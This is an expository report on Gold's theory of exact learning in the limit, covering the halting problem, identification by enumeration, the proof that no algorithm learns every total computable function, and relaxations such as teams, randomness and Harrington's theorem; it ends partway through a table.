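# Exact learning in the limit and why input-output examples cannot identify every computable function

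## What it means to learn a function exactly in the limit

Exact learning in the limit is a mathematical model of learning from examples. An algorithm, called the learner, receives examples of an unknown function one at a time and after each one outputs a program as its current guess. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually stop changing and the last program gives the right answer for every possible input, including the infinitely many inputs that no example has yet covered. E. Mark Gold introduced the model in the 1960s and used it to prove that no algorithm can learn every computable function from input-output examples alone. In their survey *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) compare the learner to a physicist who measures pairs (x, f(x)) and looks for the law connecting x with f(x). Each new measurement either agrees with the physicist's current guess or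 refutes it.

### Programs that halt and programs that do not

A function here takes a natural number or a finite string of symbols and assigns an output to it. The function is computable if some program, meaning a finite text in a fixed programming language, produces the output from the input. The choice of language doesn't matter, because every known reasonable way of making "mechanical procedure" precise has picked out the same functions, from Alonzo Church's lambda calculus to Alan Turing's machines, which read and write symbols on an unlimited tape (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025, *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*). Because programs are finite texts, we can list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and refer to each by its number. Many different programs compute the same function.

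A partial computable function is one computed by a program that may run forever on some inputs, where the function has no value. For example, a program could receive x, try n = 0, 1, 2, … until n × n = x, and then return n. It returns 7 on 49 but runs forever on 50, because it has no other stopping condition. A total computable function is one that some program computes while halting on every input. Much of the literature calls total computable functions "total recursive functions", and Papazov and Flammarion call partial computable functions "general recursive functions".

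It is easy to see on which inputs the square-root program halts, but no algorithm can determine this for all programs. Suppose an algorithm H could correctly determine, in finite time, whether any program p halts on any input x. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that D halts, and halts if H outputs that D loops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. This result, the unsolvability of the halting problem, goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

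We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no comparable test works in general for a program that runs forever, since after a million steps without an answer it might still stop at the next one. This matters for learning because a learner has to run a guessed program to check it against an example.

### Gold's criterion

Gold's 1965 paper "Limiting Recursion" studies algorithms that produce guesses forever instead of finishing with an answer at a known time. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, from some finite point on, all its guesses are correct and the same. Even the halting problem is solvable in this sense. The algorithm first guesses "runs forever", then runs the program one step at a time and changes its guess to "halts" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while it is still "runs forever", there is no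 general way to tell whether it will change.

Identification in the limit applies the same idea to learning. It starts from a class of total computable functions and a target f, which may be any member of the class. The learner knows the class but not the target. It receives an endless stream of input-output examples, pairs (x, f(x)) that show the answer and nothing about how a program reached it. The pairs may come in any order and may repeat, on the one condition that every input turns up sooner or later. After the t-th example the learner outputs a program pₜ. It identifies f on this stream if there is a finite time T such that

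pₜ = p_T for every t ≥ T, and p_T(x) = f(x) for every input x.

To identify the class, a single learner must succeed for every f in the class and on every permitted stream. The number of wrong guesses must be finite each time, but it has no fixed upper limit and can differ between targets.

Learnability in the limit is a property of a class of functions. Any single function is trivially learnable, by a learner that ignores the examples and always outputs a correct program for it. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, makes the same point about languages, against several cognitive scientists who had taken Gold to show that a single sufficiently complicated language could be unlearnable. Difficulty arises only when the same learner must handle many possible targets, because it must then tell them apart.

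The learner must succeed with examples in any order because, as Papazov and Flammarion explain, a helpful order could give away the answer. The first input might be a number that encodes a program for f, and the learner would only have to decode it. Zeugmann and Zilles prove, for a strict version of the model, that whatever a learner can do with inputs in the order 0, 1, 2, … it can also do with inputs in any order. It finds the largest m such that the pairs for all inputs from 0 to m have arrived, works from those pairs alone, and sets the rest aside until the gaps before them are filled.

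Gold sets no deadline and does not require the learner to announce that it has finished, which it usually could not do. The functions x + 1 and 2ˣ agree at x = 0 and x = 1, and a permitted stream may repeat the pair (0, 1) a million times before showing any other. Whichever of the two functions the learner has guessed by then, the rest of the stream can still come from the other. Johnson uses an argument of this kind to show that almost nothing remains learnable once the number of examples has a fixed upper limit. Johnson also thinks the lack of a limit makes the criterion a crude model of children, who do acquire their language by a certain age (after some 4.3 million sentences, on one estimate that Johnson cites). But the lack of a limit is useful for studying what is possible at all, because if a class is not identifiable even with unlimited time and data, a shortage of either cannot be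 the reason.

### Examples of a function and sentences of a language

Gold is best known for a different theorem, about languages, which is easily confused with this one. A language here is a set of finite strings, called its correct sentences. Johnson describes the two main ways of presenting a language to a learner. A "text" contains every correct sentence at least once and no incorrect ones. An "informant" supplies both correct and incorrect strings and labels each as belonging to the language or not.

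By a famous theorem, no learner can identify from texts a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. To see why, take the languages {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, together with the language of all strings of a's. An adversary presents "a" until the learner guesses {a}, then presents "a" and "aa" until the learner guesses {a, aa}, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, it fails on that finite language. Otherwise, the stream contains every string of a's, and the learner changes its guess infinitely often on the infinite language.

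A text cannot correct a guess that is too large. If the target is {a, aa} and the learner guesses "all strings of a's", every sentence it receives will agree with that guess. Examples of a function, however, also rule out wrong values. The pair (3, 8) shows that f(3) is 8, and therefore not 7 or 9, so some pair will eventually contradict any guess that computes a different total function.

A language with an informant is in effect a function whose values are yes and no. Johnson reports that Gold found more classes to be identifiable in this setting. They include the class of primitive recursive languages, roughly those for which a program can decide membership using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. The class of all languages for which an always-halting program can decide membership is still not identifiable. Gold's theorem about computable functions belongs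 with these informant results, so the obstacle is the computing that the learner has to do, rather than a lack of negative examples.

### Identification by enumeration

Behind Gold's positive results stands a very simple learner. Identification by enumeration means going through a fixed list of programs and always guessing the first one that fits the examples so far. Suppose the list begins with programs for these four functions:

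1. x + 1
2. 2ˣ
3. (x² + x + 2)/2
4. the largest number of regions into which the chords between x + 1 points on a circle can divide it

The third function is also the largest number of pieces into which x straight cuts can divide a disk. MathWorld derives the formula from the fact that, in the best arrangement, the n-th cut adds n pieces. *A000127*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists the fourth function's values as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57, 99 and so on. Suppose the fourth function is the target and the examples arrive in order.

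| x | Example f(x) | x + 1 | 2ˣ | (x² + x + 2)/2 | Chord regions | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | x + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | x + 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2ˣ |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2ˣ |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 16 | 11 | 16 | 2ˣ |
| 5 | 31 | 6 | 32 | 16 | 31 | chord regions |

All four functions fit the first two examples, so the learner guesses the first on the list, x + 1. At x = 2 the value 4 rules that out, and the learner moves to 2ˣ. That guess fits the next two examples, but at x = 5 it predicts 32 and the example is 31. The learner skips the third function, which gives 7 instead of 8 at x = 3, and guesses the fourth. The fourth function fits all six examples, and since it is the target, no later example will contradict it. The learner cannot know this, because its guess at x = 4 also fit every example it had seen, and that guess was wrong. (The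 mathematician Leo Moser used this sequence in 1949 to warn against generalising from a few cases.) A different order of examples would have changed the earlier guesses but not the final one. If (5, 31) had come first, the learner would have guessed the fourth function immediately.

In general, suppose the first program on the list that computes the target is at position k. Each of the k − 1 programs before it computes some other function, so it gives a wrong value for at least one input. Every input eventually appears in the stream, so finitely many examples rule out all k − 1 programs. The program at position k matches every example, so the learner then stays with it.

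This can take many wrong guesses, up to one for each program ahead of the target. For functions whose only values are 0 and 1, Zeugmann and Zilles present a faster method, due to Barzdin and Freivalds, for the related task of predicting the next value. The learner takes the programs in blocks and goes with the majority prediction of the surviving programs in the current block. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the survivors, and the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the target's position.

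Both methods need every program on the list to halt on every input, since otherwise a check against an example might never finish. Such lists exist for many useful classes, but no algorithm can produce one that covers all total computable functions. Given any such list, define a function whose value at x is one more than the x-th listed function's value at x. This function is total and computable, but it differs from every function on the list. A list of all programs covers every total computable function, but it also includes programs that run forever on some inputs.

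Zeugmann and Zilles describe what goes wrong with that longer list. Suppose the learner has a program i that fits the examples so far, and runs it on the input from a new example. While i is still running, the learner finds another program, j, that fits all the examples, including the new one. Switching to j discards the right answer if i is correct but slow, while waiting for i means keeping a wrong answer forever if i never halts on this input. Telling these two cases apart is the halting problem. Gold proved that no algorithm, whether it uses enumeration or another method, can learn every total computable function in the limit.

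### Exact and approximately correct learning

Most current machine learning theory uses a different standard. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, examples come from a probability distribution, and the learner must, with high probability, be right on most inputs drawn from that same distribution. If inputs above 4 turned up once in ten thousand draws, 2ˣ would be an acceptable answer to the chord problem, although it is wrong at every x from 5 onwards and so fails Gold's criterion. PAC learning is stricter about data, though, because the learner must reach the required accuracy within a number of examples that can be fixed in advance. Learning in the limit sets no such number. Shafer (2021), in the Berkeley lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, treats the limitations of Gold's definition as motivation for some of the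 choices in Valiant's. Exactness is still the natural standard for tasks that have one right answer for inputs of every length. For example, a program that adds numbers correctly up to twenty digits but drops carries in longer ones has not learned addition, even if it rarely receives longer numbers.

### Where the ideas came from

Zeugmann and Zilles trace the mathematics to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed criteria for choosing the hypothesis that best explains given data, and to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had informally anticipated several later results. Gold gave the subject its basis in the theory of computation. He defined identification in the limit in a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, then published "Limiting Recursion" in 1965 and the journal article "Language Identification in the Limit" in 1967. The 1967 article contains both the theorem about texts and the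 one about computable functions. Given its title, it is not surprising that linguists and psychologists took up the theorem about texts, while the one about computable functions stayed mostly with logicians and computer scientists.

Dana Angluin's "Queries and Concept Learning" (1988) studied learners that ask questions about the target. Recent research on neural networks has returned to the standard of exact learning. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), which cites Angluin's paper, describes small networks that learn arithmetic from intermediate steps. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion train their networks on traces, which show the visible steps of a computation but hide its internal states, because Gold's theorem implies that input-output pairs cannot identify every computable function. But the theorem is about the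 class of all total computable functions. Addition also belongs to many smaller classes that identification by enumeration can learn from input-output pairs.

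## What examples alone can identify, and the proof that they cannot identify everything

Identification by enumeration needs a list of programs that all halt on every input. In this report, a class of functions is listable if an algorithm can produce such a list with at least one correct program for every function in the class. The list may also contain repeats and programs for functions outside the class, because these lead to at most some extra wrong guesses. Every listable class is identifiable in the limit from input-output examples, and most functions that people compute in practice belong to a listable class.

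### Classes that an algorithm can list

The primitive recursive functions are the standard example. Their programs start from the constant 0, the function x + 1 and functions that pick out one of their arguments, and combine these in two ways. Composition feeds the outputs of some programs into another. Primitive recursion computes the value at y + 1 from the value at y, as in the rule x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, which defines addition as repeatedly adding 1. Repeated addition gives multiplication, and repeated multiplication gives powers.

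*Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions* (Balbach, 2025) defines the primitive recursive programs as those that never use unbounded search, an operation that tries 0, 1, 2, … until some condition holds. The square-root program that ran forever on 50 was a search of this kind. Without unbounded search, every program halts, because the number of times each loop repeats is fixed when the loop starts. An algorithm can also check a program's text for unbounded search, so it can produce the list that the learner needs by going through all texts in order and keeping the programs without it.

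The functions that are zero almost everywhere, meaning on all but finitely many inputs, form a much smaller listable class. A finite table describes each of them. For example, the table 3, 0, 7 stands for the function with values 3, 0, 7 followed by zeros forever. Kötzing (2012), in *Limits of Computational Learning*, gives a learner for this class that doesn't need to search the list. It guesses that the values seen so far continue with zeros. It deletes any zeros at the end of the table before writing the table into its guess, so that the program's text stays the same as more zeros arrive.

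### Functions with a known form of time limit

Papazov and Flammarion proved that a learner can also identify any class of functions computable within a known form of time limit. One example is the class of functions that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning within c · nᶜ steps on inputs of length n, for some constant c. The learner is given the form of this limit but not the value of c for the target function.

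The learner has a list of all programs, including those that may run forever, and a counter C that starts at 1. It runs each of the first C programs on every input seen so far, for at most C · n^C steps. A program passes if it produces the right value within the limit on all these inputs. The learner guesses the first program that passes. If none passes, it raises C by 1 and tries again.

At C = 3, for example, a program is allowed 3 · 10³ = 3,000 steps for an input of length 10. A correct program that needs 5,000 steps fails at C = 3 but passes at C = 4, where the limit is 40,000 steps. A program that runs forever on this input fails at every value of C. The learner never has to decide whether a program that is still running will eventually stop, because exceeding the limit counts as a failure, just as a wrong output does.

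To see why the guesses eventually stop changing, suppose that a correct program is at position K and stays within the limit for the constant c. Once C reaches the larger of K and c, this program passes every check, so the learner never has to raise C again. Only finitely many pairs of a program and a value of C lie within that bound. In each pair, the program either passes on every input, and is therefore correct, or fails on some input that will eventually appear in the stream. After finitely many examples, every failing pair ahead of the first one that always passes has been ruled out, and the guess no longer changes.

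For total functions, we can see this result as another case of identification by enumeration. If we give each program a time limit and have it output 0 when it hasn't finished by then, every program halts. A list that pairs every program with every constant then includes a correct one for each polynomial-time function. Papazov and Flammarion's theorem is broader, since it also covers partial computable functions, with examples only from inputs on which the function has a value. It also allows streams that leave out some inputs, in which case the final guess has to be right only on the inputs that occur.

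The same method works for exponential time and for any other computable, increasing form of limit. If we count the steps of a Turing machine, the result needs no further assumption (Corollary 13 in the paper). To extend it to every physically possible kind of computer (Theorem 12), Papazov and Flammarion assume a version of the extended Church–Turing thesis, which bounds how much slower a Turing machine is when it simulates another device.

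The method is extremely slow. The number of Turing machines with n states grows faster than exponentially in n, and so does the work of eliminating the wrong ones. Papazov and Flammarion point out that each guess could be made fast with what they call a "cheap trick". The learner stops checking after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the data and outputs the first program it has not yet discarded. It still reaches a correct program in the limit, though perhaps much later, and in the meantime its guesses may contradict examples it has already seen. A polynomial running time per guess is therefore a poor measure of how long learning takes.

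### Where the lists run out

Every total computable function has some computable time limit, if only the one that its own running time sets. It therefore belongs to some identifiable class, and a learner that knew the right form of limit in advance could find it. (Time-bound observations, which add a rough step count to each example, supply this missing knowledge.)

However, no single form of limit covers all total computable functions. The clocked programs for any one limit compute a list of functions h₀, h₁, h₂, …. Like every such list, it omits the function whose value at n is hₙ(n) + 1. A looser limit that covers this function produces a new list, which omits another function in the same way. Zeugmann and Zilles use this argument to prove that the class of all total computable functions is not listable.

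A list of all programs includes every computable function, but without a known time limit the learner can't tell slow programs from those that never halt.

These are difficulties for one method of learning. Another learner might analyse the texts of programs, look for patterns in the values, or use a method nobody has thought of yet. To show that every learner fails, we need an argument that assumes only that the learner is an algorithm.

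### The proof of Gold's theorem

No algorithm learns the class of all total computable functions in the limit from input-output observations. Papazov and Flammarion state this result for functions on finite strings and cite it as Theorem I.5 of Gold's 1967 article. The proof below follows the one in Kötzing's lecture notes. It presents the examples in the order 0, 1, 2, …, which is enough because the learner must succeed on every permitted stream, including this one. After n examples, the data are the values f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1).

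Suppose some learner L identifies every total computable function, and let L(σ) be its guess after a finite list σ of values. L outputs a guess for every such list, since every list is the beginning of some total computable function.

**Step 1: after any list σ, some continuation makes L change its guess.** Let g₀ be the function whose values are σ followed by 0s forever, and let g₁ be the function whose values are σ followed by 1s forever. Both are total and computable, so L identifies both. They differ at the first input after σ, so no program is correct for both. If L kept the guess L(σ) forever on both functions, that program would have to be correct for both. L therefore changes its guess on at least one of them after finitely many further values.

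**Step 2: an algorithm can find such a continuation.** For k = 1, 2, 3, …, the algorithm computes L's guesses on σ followed by k zeros and on σ followed by k ones. It stops as soon as one of these guesses differs from L(σ). Step 1 guarantees that the search ends. The algorithm compares the texts of the guessed programs without running them, so they need not halt.

**Step 3: repeat the search forever.** Start with the empty list σ₀, and let σₙ₊₁ be the longer list that the search finds from σₙ. Each stage keeps the earlier values and adds at least one more, so together the lists define an infinite sequence g. To compute g(x), run stages until the list has more than x values, then read off the value at x. This always finishes, so g is a total computable function.

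When L receives the values of g, its guess on σₙ₊₁ differs from its guess on σₙ for every n. So L changes its guess infinitely often and does not identify g. This contradicts the assumption that L identifies every total computable function, which proves the theorem.

The proof needs L to be an algorithm only because the program for g contains the program for L as a subroutine. Since g takes only the values 0 and 1, the theorem holds even for yes-or-no functions, which also proves the earlier statement about languages with an informant.

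### The first two stages for a particular learner

One learner for sequences of 0s and 1s starts by guessing "0 forever". It changes its guess only if some value contradicts that guess and the last three values are equal. The new guess is the data so far, followed by the last value repeated forever. This learner identifies every sequence that eventually stays at 0 or at 1, so the search in Step 2 always succeeds against it.

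| Stage | Data at the start | Current guess | If 0s follow | If 1s follow | Values added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0, 0, 0, … | no change | change after three 1s | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, … | change after three 0s | no change | 0, 0, 0 |

In stage 1 the search tries adding one value to the list, then two, then three. A single 1 contradicts the guess "0 forever", but the learner switches to "1 forever" only after three 1s, so the search ends with the list 1, 1, 1. In stage 2 more 1s would agree with this guess, but three 0s make the learner switch to "1, 1, 1, then 0 forever", and the list becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Stage 3 adds three 1s, stage 4 adds three 0s, and g repeats this block of six values forever.

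This learner could easily be improved to recognise repeating blocks as well, and it would then identify this particular g. But applying the construction to the improved learner produces a different function that it fails to identify. Against a learner that identifies 0-1 sequences by enumeration, each stage adds only one value, whichever of 0 and 1 contradicts the learner's current guess. The resulting g always differs from the learner's prediction, much as hₙ(n) + 1 differs from hₙ(n).

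We can also apply the construction to the learner for polynomial-time functions. Any sequence that is eventually all 0s or all 1s has a polynomial-time program, so the learner identifies all of these sequences, and the construction's search succeeds at every stage. The resulting g is total and computable, but the learner fails on it, so no program can compute g in polynomial time. This is expected, because the program for g repeatedly runs the learner, which is very slow. Gold's theorem therefore does not rule out identifying addition, sorting or any other function with a known form of time limit from input-output examples, and the obstacle for these functions is how long the learner's search takes.

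### Learning without a list

The identifiable classes so far have all been listable, but a method other than enumeration can identify the self-describing functions, which are not listable. A function f is self-describing if f(0) is the number of a program that computes f. To identify any such function, the learner waits for the pair (0, f(0)), outputs the program with that number, and never changes its guess.

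Such functions exist because of Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own number and use it in a calculation. For example, some program e outputs e on input 0 and (x − 1)² on every later input x, so its values are e, 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Any total computable function can replace the squares, so the class contains a copy of every total computable function, shifted by one place to follow a first value that is the number of a program for the whole sequence.

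Zeugmann and Zilles use this shift to prove that the self-describing functions are not listable. If an algorithm could list programs for all of them, we could modify each program to skip its first value and get a list of always-halting programs for all total computable functions, which is impossible. The self-describing functions are also learnable only because of the first value, since without it the learner would face the class of all total computable functions.

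Non-listable classes can also be learnable when the data contain no code that gives the answer. *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference* (Blum and Blum, 1975) introduced a class of approximations to the halting problem, with a function fᵢ for each program i that halts on every input. The value fᵢ(x) is 1 if program number x, run on its own number, halts in at most as many steps as program i takes on x, and 0 otherwise. A slower program i allows more steps, so fᵢ is 1 for more of the programs that halt on their own number, but no fᵢ is 1 for all of them.

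Stephan and Zeugmann, in *On the Uniform Learnability of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions*, credit Blum and Blum with proving that this class is learnable, and prove that it is not listable. They stress that its definition is natural and involves no self-referential coding. They also show that some computable transformation of the functions turns the class into one that no learner can identify.

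Kötzing shows that if a learner outputs only always-halting programs, whatever data it receives, then all the functions it identifies belong to a listable class. This is because running the learner on every possible finite list of values produces a list of always-halting programs that includes a correct program for each function the learner identifies. A learner that goes beyond listable classes must therefore, on some data, guess a program that fails to halt on some input.

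The learner for self-describing functions doesn't satisfy this condition. If the first value is 12, it guesses program 12, even if program 12 runs forever on some inputs. In that case the data can't come from a self-describing function, but the learner has no general way to find that out.

### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

One learner can identify every self-describing function, and another can identify every function that is zero almost everywhere, but no single learner can do both. Suppose the first values are 12, 0, 0, 0. The target may be the function that program 12 computes, or it may be a function that is zero almost everywhere. If program 12 outputs 5 on input 2, the learner can rule it out. But if program 12 is still running on input 2, the learner can't tell whether it will ever halt, which is the same problem it faces with the list of all programs.

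Kötzing states the theorem and leaves an easier version as an exercise, while Balbach gives a full proof. Suppose a learner L identifies every function that is zero almost everywhere. For each number j, we construct a function ψⱼ on which L fails. We set its first value to j, then repeat the following step forever.

Let b be the list of values so far. The construction searches for a number k such that L, given b followed by k zeros, guesses a program that outputs 0 at the next input. Some guessed programs may never halt, so the search runs them in parallel for more and more steps. It eventually succeeds, because L identifies the function "b, then 0 forever" and so its guesses on that function are correct from some point on. The construction then adds the k zeros to the list, followed by a 1. The guessed program outputs 0 at the input where ψⱼ outputs 1, so the guess is wrong for ψⱼ.

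For every j, L makes infinitely many wrong guesses on ψⱼ and therefore doesn't identify it. By Kleene's theorem, some j is the number of a program for ψⱼ. Since ψⱼ(0) = j, this function is self-describing. So a learner that identifies all functions that are zero almost everywhere fails on at least one self-describing function.

For example, suppose the learner always continues the data with zeros. After the single value j, it predicts 0, so the construction adds a 1. It predicts 0 again after j, 1, so the construction adds another 1. The function ψⱼ is therefore j followed by 1s forever, and the learner wrongly predicts 0 at every step.

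Balbach proves that the union of two listable classes is always listable, since an algorithm can take programs alternately from the two lists. For two learners in general, there may be no single algorithm that learns every function either of them can learn.

There is also no largest identifiable class. By Gold's theorem, every identifiable class omits some total computable function f. Given a learner for the class, we can build a new one that identifies f as well as everything in the class. The new learner guesses a program for f until an example contradicts it, then follows the old learner.

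### A computer-checked proof

Balbach wrote these proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument against fixed logical rules). The first hundred or so pages of the document develop the theory of computable functions, including a universal program that can run all others and several versions of Kleene's theorem. Gold's theorem then follows from the theorem about the union. All self-describing functions and all functions that are zero almost everywhere are total and computable, so a learner for every total computable function would also learn the union.

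The checked theorem is somewhat stronger than Gold's because it also covers learners that may switch between different programs forever, as long as every guess from some point on is correct. Making such a learner change its guess infinitely often doesn't prove that it fails, because the new program might compute the same function as the old one. Balbach's construction therefore runs the guessed programs and makes infinitely many of them predict a wrong value, whereas the proof with 0s and 1s only has to compare the programs' texts.

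## Whether stronger learners or weaker demands escape the proof

Gold's theorem is about a single deterministic algorithm that takes whatever examples arrive and has to settle on an error-free program. Most ways of relaxing these conditions make more classes learnable, but only a few make the class of all total computable functions learnable.

### Choosing the inputs

Papazov and colleagues cite Theorem I.3 of Gold's 1967 article for the result that the impossibility remains even if the learner can ask for f(x) at inputs of its own choice instead of waiting for data.

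Choosing inputs doesn't let a learner succeed on more classes of functions, because a passive learner can imitate an active one. The passive learner runs the active learner as a subroutine and stores every pair that arrives. When the active learner asks for f(50), the passive learner looks for the pair (50, f(50)) in its store. If the pair isn't there yet, the passive learner repeats its last guess until the pair arrives, which must happen because every input eventually appears. The active learner gets the same answers it would get by choosing inputs itself, so the passive learner makes the same guesses with some delays. The delays can be enormous, so choosing inputs may still save a lot of time.

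Papazov and colleagues draw the same conclusion for reinforcement learning, where a system tries answers and receives rewards. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, we can calculate it for any answer once we know f(x). The reward therefore contains no more information than the pair (x, f(x)).

The imitation requires a complete memory. Zeugmann and Zilles describe learners, introduced by Rolf Wiehagen, that keep only their current guess and the newest pair. These learners cannot identify the class consisting of the functions that are zero almost everywhere and the self-describing functions that never take the value 0. An ordinary learner can identify this class by guessing program number f(0) until a 0 appears, and from then on treating the target as zero almost everywhere. The learners with limited memory fail because they can't keep all the earlier values they would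 need after the switch. Wiehagen proved that they succeed if they can also ask for one value of f at each step.

### Helpful orders of examples

Papazov and colleagues limit their claim about reinforcement learning to training "without a helpful curriculum". This limit is necessary because a teacher who knows the target can encode the number of a correct program in the first input. An order that is the same for every target can't convey this information, and the proof of Gold's theorem already covers learners that rely on the order 0, 1, 2, ….

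The message can be much less specific than a whole program. Zeugmann and Zilles present a learner, due to Wiehagen, that can identify every total computable function if its first input is a number at least as large as the number of some correct program.

The learner starts with the programs numbered 0 to s, at least one of which is correct. It combines them into one program that runs them all in parallel and outputs the first value any of them produces. After each new example, the learner runs the programs until at least one has produced the right value on every input seen so far. It discards those that have produced a wrong value by then, combines the remaining programs in the same way, and guesses the resulting program.

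The combined program needs an answer from only one of its parts, so a part that runs forever doesn't stop it from answering. The learner never discards a correct program, so it discards at most s programs and its guess eventually stops changing. The final guess fits every example, so it is correct on every input.

Without the bound, a learner could try s = 0, 1, 2, … in turn. But if s is too small, there may be an input on which none of the programs ever produces the right value. The learner would then search forever, and it has no general way to tell this from a slow search.

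### Chance and teams

A random learner flips coins while it works. Under the definition in Ambainis's *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, it identifies a class with probability p if, for each function in the class, it succeeds with probability at least p. A team is a finite set of learners, at least one of which must succeed on each function, though nobody has to know which one. Smith introduced team learning in *The power of pluralism for automatic program synthesis* (1982). Zeugmann and Zilles illustrate it with several robots sent to explore a planet, where it is enough for one of them to learn how the planet behaves.

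Teams can do more than single learners. No single learner can identify all self-describing functions and all functions that are zero almost everywhere, but a team of two can, with one member for each kind. A learner that flips a coin to choose which member to follow succeeds with probability 1/2.

Still, no finite team can identify every total computable function. We can show this by extending the proof of Gold's theorem. Suppose a team of m learners could identify every such function.

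Suppose that, for every team member and every finite list of values, some continuation of the list makes that member change its guess. We search for such a continuation for each member in turn, extending the list each time, and then start again with the first member. Repeating this forever defines a total computable function on which every member changes its guess infinitely often, so the whole team fails.

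Otherwise, some member L never changes its guess after a certain list σ, whatever values follow. We add one value to σ that differs from what L's guessed program outputs at the next input. (If the program runs forever there, any value will do.) L is now wrong on every function that begins with the longer list, so the other m − 1 members must cover all these functions. We apply the same argument to them, using only lists that extend this one. After at most m rounds, either the team fails as in the first case or no members are left to cover the remaining functions.

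In *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues derive a stronger version, which they credit to Smith. This version also covers teams whose members may switch between correct programs forever.

Random learners also fail, by a theorem of Leonard Pitt that Zeugmann and Zilles report. A class is learnable with probability 1/n exactly when a team of n learners can identify it, and any probability between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n gives the same classes as 1/n. A random learner that succeeds with probability above 1/2 therefore identifies only classes that a deterministic learner can also identify. If a random learner could identify every total computable function with probability one in a million, some team of a million learners would identify them all, which is impossible.

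This argument only works if the same minimum probability of success applies to every function. A learner that picks program i with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ and guesses it forever has some chance of success on every computable function, even though it ignores the data. But that chance gets arbitrarily small for some functions, so no single minimum applies to all of them.

Ambainis reports a result by Rūsiņš Freivalds that, if the learner may output only one guess, randomness helps at a success probability of 2/3 but not above it. Under the same restriction, a team of four learners in which two must succeed can learn more than a team of two in which one must, even though half must succeed in both.

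### Correct programs that keep changing

In behaviourally correct learning, the learner's guesses must all be correct from some point on, but they may be different programs that give the same outputs. According to Zeugmann and Zilles, Jerome Feldman first considered the idea for languages, Janis Barzdin made it precise for functions, and John Case and Carl Smith named it.

Letting the learner switch between correct programs forever makes more classes learnable. Kötzing considers the functions g for which all but finitely many of the values g(0), g(1), g(2), … are numbers of programs for g itself. The learner guesses the latest value. Its guesses are correct from some point on, although the program may keep changing. Kötzing proves that no learner can identify this class if it has to settle on one program. Barzdin and Karlis Podnieks proved that the advantage disappears if the learner outputs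 only finitely many different programs on each function.

The theorem that Balbach checked by computer shows that behaviourally correct learning can't cover all total computable functions. Kötzing also proves that a class is learnable in this way exactly when some algorithm, for each function in the class, predicts every next value correctly from some point on.

We can turn a learner into a predictor by running its current guess on the next input. To build a learner from a predictor, we have the learner guess a program that stores the data so far and uses the predictor to continue them, treating each prediction as a further value. Once the predictor has made its last mistake on the target, every program the learner guesses is correct. Since no learner can identify every computable function, no algorithm eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly.

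We could also let the learner make wrong guesses forever, as long as a fixed fraction of its guesses is correct in the long run. Podnieks studied this version, and Pitt proved that requiring a fraction of 1/n is again equivalent to using a team of n learners, except that here the members may keep changing their programs. So even a learner that only has to get one guess in a thousand right will fail on some total computable function.

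### Programs with finitely many errors

We can instead require the learner to settle on a final program but let that program be wrong on some inputs, counting running forever as an error. Case and Smith (1983), in *Comparison of identification criteria for machine inductive inference*, studied what happens as the number of permitted errors grows. Each additional permitted error makes more classes learnable, and permitting any finite number of errors, with no fixed limit, makes still more learnable. Zeugmann and Zilles credit this hierarchy to Barzdin and to Case and Smith.

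Behaviourally correct learning is more powerful than any of these. Suppose a learner has settled on a program that is wrong only at inputs 3 and 8. We can add a table of all the examples seen so far and have the program use it for any input it contains. Once the examples for 3 and 8 have arrived, the program is correct everywhere. But because the locations of the errors are unknown, the learner has to keep extending the table, so the text of its guess changes with each new example.

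A learner that settles on a program with finitely many errors can't cover all total computable functions, because we could turn it into a behaviourally correct learner that did, and no such learner exists. Gold's result still holds if we relax just one requirement, either by allowing finitely many errors or by not requiring the learner to settle on one program.

### Harrington's theorem

Leo Harrington proved that all total computable functions become learnable if the learner may keep changing its program and each program may be wrong on finitely many inputs. Harrington told Case and Smith of the result privately, and it became known through their paper.

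In Kötzing's construction, the learner guesses a program after n examples that contains the values f(0), …, f(n − 1). On input x, the guessed program runs each of the first n programs on the list of all programs for at most x steps on each of the inputs 0 to n − 1. If any of them produces all n values within this time, the guessed program runs the first such program on x and outputs the result. Otherwise, it outputs 0.

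Let p be the first program on the list that computes f. Each earlier program gives a wrong value or runs forever on at least one input. Once the data contain such an input for every earlier program, none of them can pass the test. Program p passes whenever x is at least the longest time p needs on any of the n data inputs. For all these x, the guess copies p and is correct.

For smaller x, program p may not have had enough time, and the guess may then output 0 or copy a later program that fits the data but is wrong on x. This can happen for only finitely many x, so the guess has finitely many errors.

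The learner never has to determine whether a slow program will halt, because the guessed program tests the candidates itself and allows more time on larger inputs. This approach has a drawback, however. Suppose p takes 2ʸ steps on input y, and we add the table of data to each guess so that the guess is correct on the inputs already seen.

| Examples seen (n) | Longest time p needs on them | Inputs on which the guess may be wrong |
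|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 steps | 10 to 511 |
| 20 | 524,288 steps | 20 to 524,287 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 steps | 30 to 536,870,911 |

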